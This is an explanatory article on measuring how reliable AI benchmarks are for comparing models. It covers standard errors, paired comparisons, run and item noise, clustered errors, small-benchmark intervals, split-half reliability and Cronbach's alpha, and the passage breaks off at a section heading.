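# How to Measure Whether an AI Benchmark Is Reliable Enough to Compare Models

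## Benchmark scores, measurement error and reliability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for grading the responses, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each model usually gets a single score, such as the percentage of tasks it solved. This score is a measurement, and it would vary somewhat with different questions of the same kind, another run, a different wording of the prompt or another grader. A benchmark is reliable enough to compare two models when the gap between their scores is large compared with these variations.

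Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with a table of results, in which the model scored 69.9% on the benchmark FrontierSWE v2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the benchmark has 34 long tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Each model attempts each task five times, with up to 20 hours per attempt, and earns between 0 and 100%. Averaged over 34 tasks, a 4.4-point lead equals full marks on about one and a half tasks.

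If the makers wrote another 34 tasks from the same fields and to the same standard, Fable's advantage would have to extend across that kind of work for it to lead again, and not rest on two or three tasks that happened to suit it. Five attempts would have to be enough to even out luck between runs, and the grading would have to give similar marks to similar work, whichever model produced it.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable the ranking is on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. Two of its 173 entries shared first place at 79.2%. Using a method called the bootstrap, the researchers drew tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, then recomputed every score and ranked the entries again. Over 5,000 redraws, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model 26.4%. Each redraw had only 268 tasks,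 for technical reasons related to ties, so the ranking changed more than it would on a new full-size test. Even so, the top three entries are nearly tied.

### Items, the response matrix and the true score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with the rule that grades it. A benchmark's raw result is a response matrix, a table of scores with one row per model and one column per item. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* data, from a benchmark of long programming tasks, the matrix has 68 rows and 113 columns. It contains 36,289 responses, more than four per cell on average, because models attempt the same task repeatedly. Epoch AI notes that each configuration on the benchmark's public leaderboard runs the full set of tasks four times.

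Most leaderboards publish only the average of each row, which is the model's accuracy when items are marked right or wrong. In the invented matrix below, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Models A and B have the same results on the first two items, so their order depends on the other three. If the makers had written a second item like item 5 instead of item 3, B would have led A by 80% to 60%. C comes last in both versions.

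Classical test theory, the oldest statistical theory of testing, describes this with one equation:

$$X = T + E$$

Here X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. The true score is the average a model would get over unlimited equivalent repetitions of the test. It can't be observed directly, and calling it "true" doesn't mean that the test measures the right thing. The error is the difference between an observed score and the true score, so it averages zero over all the repetitions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, dates the equation to the early twentieth century and argues that nearly all current evaluations implicitly rely on it, since they report a simple average as a model's capability.

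Benchmark makers discard many candidate items, and Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, argues that a ranking describes only the population of items that pass this selection. An equivalent repetition of the test therefore uses new items selected by the same process. Models may rank in the same order when the test is repeated this way, yet rank differently on all tasks of the kind being tested. If the makers used some models' answers to decide which items to discard, the comparison can also penalise those models or their close relatives.

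The standard error is the typical size of E, the chance difference between a measured score and the true score. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the measured score. If the test were repeated many times with fresh items, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true score. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, based on 730 programming problems, includes such intervals. Two models from 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 43.72% and 42.70%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the intervals run from roughly 40.1% to 47.3% and from 39.1% to 46.3%, which is wide compared with the one-point gap between the models. The overlap does not prove the models equal. Both attempted the same problems, so a paired comparison, problem by problem, can detect smaller gaps than the intervals suggest.

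### Reliability depends on the models compared

A standard error belongs to a single score, whereas reliability concerns how well a test separates a group of models. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the true part's share of the total:

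$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits this formulation to a 1968 textbook by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. A reliability of 1 means that all the differences between observed scores are real, and 0 means that they are all due to chance.

The same benchmark can have high reliability for one group of models and low reliability for another. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists scores for Alibaba's Qwen models on GPQA, a set of 448 hard science questions with four answer choices each. Six Qwen3 models range from 29.0% to 57.8%. The five smallest Qwen models listed, two of which are also among those six, range only from 24.6% to 29.7%. With 448 right-or-wrong questions, the standard error at these scores is a little over two points, a much larger share of the second group's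 5.1-point range than of the first group's 28.8-point range.

| | Six Qwen3 models | Five smallest Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of observed scores | 136.7 | 5.5 |
| Variance of error | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Variance of true scores (the difference) | 131.5 | 1.1 |
| Reliability | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The questions are identical and the measurement error is nearly the same, but reliability is much lower for the small models because their scores hardly differ. Blind guessing earns 25%, and the test is too hard to distinguish these models. With so few models, neither reliability figure is precise, but the difference between them is far too large to be caused by rounding.

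Close competition at the top of a leaderboard has the same effect. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used language models as judges to grade responses from several dozen AI systems on four sets of items. On a set that Anand had selected for its power to separate systems, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in scores. That share fell to 1.9% among ten frontier models, the most capable at the time. Only one of the four sets, Arena-Hard, separated the frontier models about as well as it separated the wider group.

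Reliability also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Many benchmarks run a model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools or take several steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. If a model scores higher because its scaffold suits it well, the difference is real for a customer who will buy the pair, but it counts as error when a researcher wants to know which model is better.

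The reliability of a test also equals the correlation expected between its scores and those on an equivalent test. The correlation between two lists of scores is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the scores on one list rise in a straight line with those on the other, and 0 when there is no such trend. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which ranks 25 entries, scores from runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.98 or more, yet only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict under all three seeds. The scores were steadier than the individual verdicts because each score averaged many of them.

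Neighbouring models can swap ranks even when the correlation is high, because widely separated models contribute most to it. Kendall's tau measures the correlation between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.87 between the public tasks and a held-out set in the same benchmark, which means that about 20 of the 300 possible pairs of models changed order, assuming no ties.

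### Reliability and validity

A benchmark is valid if it measures the quality it is said to measure. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a numerical reasoning test, which should not depend on language proficiency. If the questions were hard to read, a model that calculates well but reads badly would keep failing, and its scores would be stable but understate its arithmetic ability.

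Anand found something similar with SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that human experts have also rated. The reliability of the scores rose from 0.711 with one AI judge and ten articles to 0.959 with nine judges and fifty articles. But however many judges and articles Anand used, the panel recovered only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, which are the ones people usually look at. Chance alone would recover 18.8%. Across all the systems, the judges agreed with the experts fairly well, with a tau of 0.710 at best. The study covers one quality of one rather dated task, so the numbers may not carry over to other judged benchmarks.

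In Anand's main experiment, neighbouring systems in the true top ten differ by about 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and a single judge puts them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. A test this unreliable cannot validly rank those neighbours, however well its questions are chosen. A developer in the interview study *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) called reliability a "necessary but not sufficient condition for validity".

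Disagreement between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can be a sign of poor validity. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares the rankings of 12 models on four safety benchmarks. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, was 0.10, no higher than would be expected from random orderings. The model Grok 4.20 was the most unsafe on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, since most of the tests used only 50 items per model. But reversals that large are more easily explained if the benchmarks measure different things, in which case none of them can be used as a measure of safety in general.

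### Random and systematic error

Random error changes from one repetition to the next, and averaging reduces it. Using four times as many independent items halves the standard error. Systematic error pushes a score the same way every time, so averaging does not reduce it, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for it.

In Anthropic's launch table, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, but Franzen notes that Fable ran at very high reasoning effort and Carbon at medium. More runs would make both scores more precise but wouldn't correct for the difference in reasoning effort.

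The same influence can bias results in one evaluation design and cancel or average out in another. When Anand had judges choose the better of two responses, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often if its response came first. Always showing the same system first therefore biases the result, but showing every pair in both orders cancels the bias. Similarly, if an evaluator tests all models with one prompt wording, any advantage it gives to one model recurs in every repetition. Drawing wordings at random from a large pool averages out that advantage. This is why adding items has limited benefit. Hardy and colleagues estimated that where the main uncertainty came from having tried few scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

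Ranking models by score can turn random error into systematic error. Luck raises some scores and lowers others, but the top-ranked model is more likely to have had good luck, so its score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that it inflated the shared top score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points.

### Five sources of error

| Source | What can change the score | How researchers measure it |
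|---|---|---|
| Items | Another, equally good set of questions | Standard errors, split-half reliability, item response theory |
| Runs | A different answer to the same item on another run | Repeated runs |
| Prompt format | Another wording or layout of the same item | The same items in several formats |
| Grader | Another judge or scoring rule for the same response | Several graders on the same responses, with variance decomposition |
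| Answer key | A wrong or too narrow reference answer or test | Audits of the key |

Split-half reliability is the agreement between models' scores on two halves of the items. Item response theory predicts each answer from the model's ability and the item's properties, such as difficulty. Variance decomposition divides the spread of scores among the factors that an experiment varied.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the error from items data noise and the error from runs prediction noise. Repeating the same questions reveals only prediction noise. Prompts and graders can affect scores as much as either. Anand tested each model under three prompt configurations, and differences between configurations of the same model accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems on the MT-Bench items. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combines the prompts of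 several harm benchmarks with one another's scoring methods. The measured rate of unsafe responses had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scoring method changed, and 9.9 points when only the set of prompts changed.

Errors in the answer key are harder to see. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a task has several legitimate answers and each evaluation accepts only one of them, drawn at random, the scores from two evaluations cannot correlate perfectly. In practice the key usually stays fixed, so its mistakes are systematic. A correct response to a wrongly keyed item is marked wrong on every run, and finding out why requires inspecting the item.

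A reliability coefficient reflects only the sources of variation present in the data. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers one AI judge that applies a checklist to many responses under a single prompt. In this case, a standard coefficient of internal consistency describes the set of responses, not the judge, because the data include no second judge that could have disagreed with the first.

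### From testing people to testing models

These tools come from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, which draws on more than a century of work on human tests. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the field starts from the idea that a test is a sample of behaviour and therefore carries sampling error. By 1964 Thomas Evans had written a program that solved parts of intelligence tests, but AI researchers were slower to adopt the methods for checking a test. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) reports knowing of almost no studies of the quality of prominent leaderboards.

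Models do not tire, so they can take much longer tests than people can. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 15,908 questions. Federiakin concludes that with so many items the standard error becomes vanishingly small and reliability is generally not a concern. This is right about the error from items on very long tests, but the other four sources of error remain, and benchmarks of long tasks, such as FrontierSWE, again have few items. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the same problem in practical assessments of people, where a score depends heavily on which tasks a person happens to get.

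Benchmarks often have many items but are tested on few models, many of which are related. A researcher learns less about how models vary from six Qwen3 models of different sizes than from six unrelated ones. Reliability is also hard to estimate from a small group, because the formula uses the variance between models. In Anand's data, the uncertainty about that variance was larger than the estimate, whereas the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap that can be distinguished from chance, was known to within about 7%. The minimum detectable difference is also more useful for comparing two particular models.

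The greatest advantage of testing models rather than people is that evaluators can repeat a test exactly. A person remembers a question they have already seen, but an evaluator can give a model the same item a hundred times from the same starting point and measure the run noise directly. This only works if the model generates a new response each time. In Anand's experiment, the service that relayed requests to the judges had stored their earlier replies, so 99.8% of the repeated gradings were at first identical copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

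## Error from a limited number of questions

An evaluator can rerun a benchmark as often as the budget allows, but good new items are slow and expensive to write, so most benchmarks have a fixed and fairly small number of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied standard formulas from experimental statistics to this problem, and much of the later work on benchmark error builds on it. Miller assumes that the items are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items, so the model's true score is its average over that population.

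### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model would pass a share *p* of the population. Its score on one randomly drawn item is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the average squared distance from *p* is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging over *N* independent items divides this variance by *N*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

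Evaluators don't know *p*, so they use the measured accuracy instead. A model that passes 80% of 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval extends 3.5 points to either side.

If items can earn partial credit, scores usually vary less than this formula implies, so evaluators should calculate the variance from the item scores. Miller notes that Meta used the right-or-wrong formula for all scores in its Llama 3 report, which makes some of the intervals too wide. The formula still gives a rough upper limit on the standard error. For Fable 5.2's score of 69.9% on the 34 tasks of FrontierSWE v2, that limit is 7.9 points.

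### Two models on the same items

If two models answer separate sets of items, their errors are independent and the variances add, so the standard error of the gap between their scores is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. For two models near 80% on 500 items each, this is 2.5 points. A gap is significant at the 5% level if two equally good models would show one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 5.0 points here.

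Usually both models answer the same items. If the draw happens to include many hard ones, both scores fall together and the gap changes little. The covariance measures how far the two models' item scores rise and fall together, and a paired comparison subtracts it twice:

$$SE(A-B) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{N}}$$

In this invented example, two models answer the same 500 items:

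| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 360 | 49 |
| A fails | 31 | 60 |

Model A scores 81.8% and Model B scores 78.2%. The variances of their per-item scores are 0.149 and 0.170. The covariance is the share of items that both pass minus the product of the two accuracies, which is 0.720 − 0.640 = 0.080. Ignoring the covariance gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the gap, so the 3.6-point lead is 1.4 standard errors. Including it reduces the standard error to 1.8 points, so the lead is 2.0 standard errors, just enough for significance.

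Only the 80 items on which the models disagree help to show which is better, because items that both pass or both fail don't separate them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point in comparing versions of a system that answers questions about long videos. A 3.0-point gain from one type of change was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another, because the versions compared for the 3.0-point gain disagreed on far fewer items.

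In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured the benefit of pairing on 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. At the median, an unpaired comparison needed 2.15 times as many items as a paired one to detect the same gap. Readers can make paired comparisons only if the leaderboard publishes the response matrix, which records each model's result on each item. An error bar for each model isn't enough, because the covariance between two models' results differs from pair to pair.

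### Item-sampling noise and run noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Sida Wang of Meta, separates the error from items and the error from runs with the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

Here *x* is the item drawn and *ε* is the chance element in a run. The first term on the right, item-sampling noise, is the variance between the model's expected scores on different items. The second, run noise, is the variance between runs on the same item, averaged over items. If the model answers every item *K* times and the evaluator averages the results, only the run noise shrinks:

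$$SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{item}^2 + \sigma_{run}^2/K}{N}}$$

Miller considers a model whose chances of passing the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item-sampling variance is then 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. Using two runs instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can remove run noise without reducing the total variance. At temperature zero, a model taking a true-or-false test always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. An item it used to pass 60% of the time becomes a certain pass, and one it passed 40% of the time becomes a certain failure. In Miller's example, this eliminates the run noise but triples the item-sampling variance to 1/4, so the total is the same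 as for a single run at the original temperature.

The average of only five runs on an item still contains run noise, so the spread of these averages overstates item-sampling noise unless the evaluator subtracts the run noise. Wang tested this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using about 1,000 real answers per problem as the reference. Without the correction, estimates of the paired item-sampling variance from five answers per problem were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

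In a paired comparison, the item-sampling term is the variance of the *difference* between the two models' expected scores on each item. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out, but the two run variances add because random variation in one model's score on an item is independent of the other's. Pairing therefore works best when combined with repeated runs, which reduce this run noise.

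### How large each kind of noise is

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of item-level results from many benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the paired standard error with one run per item was close to the standard error of a single model's accuracy:

$$SE(A-B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error gives a quick check on a published gap between two models. With 500 questions and accuracies near 80%, it is 1.8 points, so the gap must be about 3.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

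The rule holds exactly for two equally accurate models whose item scores have a correlation of 0.5, because the covariance then removes half of the combined variance. Kotawala's median saving of 2.15 implies a correlation slightly above 0.5, so those data fit the rule well. Wang derives the rule by assuming that both models have the same chance of passing any given item and that most of these chances are close to 0 or 1. The rule fails when models score near chance on a test where they can guess, such as a multiple-choice test, because lucky guesses are unrelated between models.

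HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, illustrates how much the method of comparison matters. For typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy, Wang gives these figures:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
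| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The large improvement in the last row is possible because run noise usually exceeded item-sampling noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, the item-sampling standard error was typically less than half the run standard error. But the balance depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, run noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and item-sampling noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. Wang's data cover only tests of correctness, so the pattern may not extend to other kinds of benchmark.

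Repeated runs can help much less when measuring a single model's score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. This is compatible with Wang's result because a single score includes all the variation in difficulty between items, much of which cancels when two models are compared on the same items, and because the low temperature reduced run noise.

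Zhou and colleagues also calculated how to divide a budget between adding problems and repeating runs. Five runs per problem minimise the error of a single score if adding a verified problem costs about 88 times as much as one run. If new problems were free, it would be best to use as many as possible and run each one once.

### Training curves

Developers often plot a model's benchmark score as training proceeds. Every point on these curves comes from the same items, so the scatter along them reflects run noise but not item-sampling noise. If the items happen to suit a new training method better than an old one, the new method's curve will stay above the old one's throughout, and the improvement will look dependable even if it wouldn't hold on other items.

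In an extreme case, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52 on every repetition. But a model with a true accuracy of 50% would typically score about 5 points higher or lower on another 100 questions, so a two-point lead is weak evidence of which model would do better on new questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, one of which was ahead at every step. When Wang redrew the 500 tasks with the bootstrap and compared the runs unpaired, their order often reversed. In a paired comparison, the lead was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of the model raised it to 3.5. The curves had given the right impression because item-sampling noise was only about a sixth as large as run noise, which developers can't know from the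 curves alone.

### The minimum detectable difference

A test can easily miss a real gap. If model A's true lead is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured lead will fall below the significance threshold about half the time. To detect a lead in 80% of tests, the usual target, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE(A-B) \approx 2.8 \times SE(A-B)$$

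With 500 items and accuracies near 80%, an observed gap of 3.5 points between two models is statistically significant, but a true gap must be 5.0 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That chance is called the power of the test.

Kotawala gives an example from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion with 10,042 items. Two older open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, differed by 0.46 points. One standard test put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at 0.049, just under the 5% threshold, while an exact version put it at 0.054. Detecting a true gap of that size 80% of the time would take about twice as many items.

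Solving the formula for *N* gives the number of items that a new benchmark needs. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between two models, then

$$N = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Miller uses a variance of 1/9 to calculate that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 items, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Under Miller's assumptions of evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, the variance should be 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727 items. But those assumptions leave out run noise. If two models near 80% accuracy attempt each item once, the rule of thumb gives a variance of 0.16 and a requirement of about 1,400 items, so Miller's recommended minimum is, if anything, low.

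When the number of questions is fixed, more runs can partly compensate for having too few. For a benchmark of 198 questions, Miller calculates that increasing the number of runs from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected variance, it falls from about 12.9 to 6.8 points.

### Items that share a source

The formulas so far assume that each question is an independent draw. But many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or the same question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to fail most of the questions about it, so further questions about that passage add less information than questions about a new one.

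Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. For each cluster *c*, such as a passage, the evaluator adds up how far its items' scores lie above or below the average score. If $D_c$ is this total, then

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. DROP was therefore only as precise as a test with about 1,030 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering increased the standard error by 10%.

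When clusters are of equal size, clustering multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same cluster. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to produce many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details such as the numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With ten versions from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

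Shared sources mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. For the median entry, differences between projects accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. When the sample contains only one project, a bootstrap that redraws whole projects can't estimate the variation between projects, and in Qiu's test its intervals never contained the full score. Estimating *ρ* from other models' earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly restored coverage to about 94%.

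### Small benchmarks

The 1.96 multiplier comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation. If a model passes all 20 items of a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

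In simulated tests of 100 items with known true accuracies, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on simulated tests of 3, 10 and 30 items. Clustered and paired versions of the intervals had the same weakness, as did the ordinary bootstrap.

For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval includes every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, where each standard error is calculated from that possible true accuracy rather than from the measured one. The Bayesian method initially treats all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. If a model passes 20 out of 20 questions, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%. For clustered or paired data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models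 that represent the correlations explicitly.

The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. In tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many items are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use. The approximation's error is fairly small at 100 independent items, whereas ignoring the fact that DROP questions share passages made the interval three times too narrow.

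### Whether a fixed benchmark is a sample

Miller's population of similar questions is hypothetical, and leaderboards typically test every model on the same questions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats the benchmark as the whole population. On this view, sampling error arises only if an evaluator saves money by asking some of the questions and estimating the results on the rest.

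*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes a model that always passes half of a benchmark's problems and always fails the other half. It scores 50% every time, so its score on these problems has no sampling error. The ordinary formula would still give a standard error of 1.6 points for 1,000 problems. That figure instead measures how far the score might be from the model's accuracy on all problems of this kind.

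A common shortcut is to count five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that this produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for performance on the same 99.

Item-sampling noise can be ignored when the conclusion concerns only the items in the test. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are all published, and a set of important open problems that people want solved for their own sake. A model that proves a famous conjecture has achieved something even though the sample size is one. Ye adds audits of a fixed collection of items, and comparisons of two models on the same problems. Ignoring the noise in such comparisons is right only if the reader wants to know which model does better on those particular problems. Someone choosing a model for programming work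 wants to know how it will do on other tasks, so item-sampling noise matters. Run noise matters in either case, unless the model gives the same answers every time.

Treating the questions as a random sample is still an idealisation. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 newest public problems on a programming website and later dropped one because of missing data. They acknowledge that they did not draw these problems at random from any defined population.

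*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The report applies this distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the model that scored higher would probably do so again on the same questions, but could well score lower on a new set.

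## Split-half reliability and internal consistency

The most direct way to find out whether a ranking would hold on new items is to write a second benchmark of the same kind and test the models again, but few benchmarks have a second version. The split-half method instead divides the existing items into two shorter tests and checks whether the models' scores on them agree. It requires only the response matrix.

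### The split-half procedure

1. Divide the items at random into two equal halves.
2. Calculate every model's score on each half.
3. Correlate the two lists of scores across the models. Call the result *r*.
4. Estimate the reliability of the whole benchmark with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*).
5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

Step 4 is necessary because *r* is the reliability of a test with only half the items. If the errors on the two halves are independent, averaging the halves leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged and cuts the error variance in two. With $\sigma_E^2$ as the error variance of a half-test score,

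$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/2} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the halves correlate at 0.80, the reliability of the whole is 1.60/1.80, or 0.89. The general version predicts the effect of making a test *n* times as long:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}$$

Ellis (2023) proves in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* that drawing items at random from a large pool is enough for the formula to work when the test is long, even if the items measure several abilities. Many textbooks state a stricter requirement, that the parts be parallel, with identical true scores and error variances, which real items rarely satisfy. In simulations of short tests, the formula was nearly unbiased for items that measured one ability but could overestimate reliability for items that measured several. *Can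 LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that the formula is also only approximate for correlations between rankings.

Step 5 keeps the result from depending on one chance split. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to divide 100 items into equal halves, so researchers usually sample a few hundred or a thousand of them.

### KR-20 and Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha gives the average over all possible splits without any splitting. For *k* items,

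$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between models on item *i* and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total points. The average is exact if each split's reliability comes from a variant of the Spearman-Brown formula that allows the halves to have unequal spreads. When models that pass one item also tend to pass the others, their totals spread out and alpha rises. For items marked right or wrong, $\sigma_i^2$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of models that pass the item, and the coefficient is called KR-20.

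In the invented matrix, models A, B and C pass four, three and one of the five items. All three pass item 1, so its variance is zero. The other four items each have a variance of 2/9, for a sum of 0.89, and the variance of the models' total scores is 1.56. KR-20 is therefore 1.25 × (1 − 0.89/1.56), or 0.54.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) also gives a standardised form of alpha, which depends only on the number of items and the average correlation between them. This is the Spearman-Brown formula starting from a single item. If 500 items have an average correlation of 0.02, alpha is 0.91. A long benchmark can therefore be internally consistent even if its items have little in common, so a high alpha does not show that they measure one ability.

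A low alpha is not always a fault either. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.56 across five task scores, but the tasks are meant to measure different things. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, sensibly calls for developers to demonstrate internal consistency only among items that evaluate the same capability.

The meaning of alpha also depends on what is used as the items in the formula. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about images, uses repeated runs as the items. A high alpha then means that a model tends to miss the same questions on every run. Alpha calculated this way doesn't measure whether the benchmark ranks different models consistently.

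### The standard error of measurement

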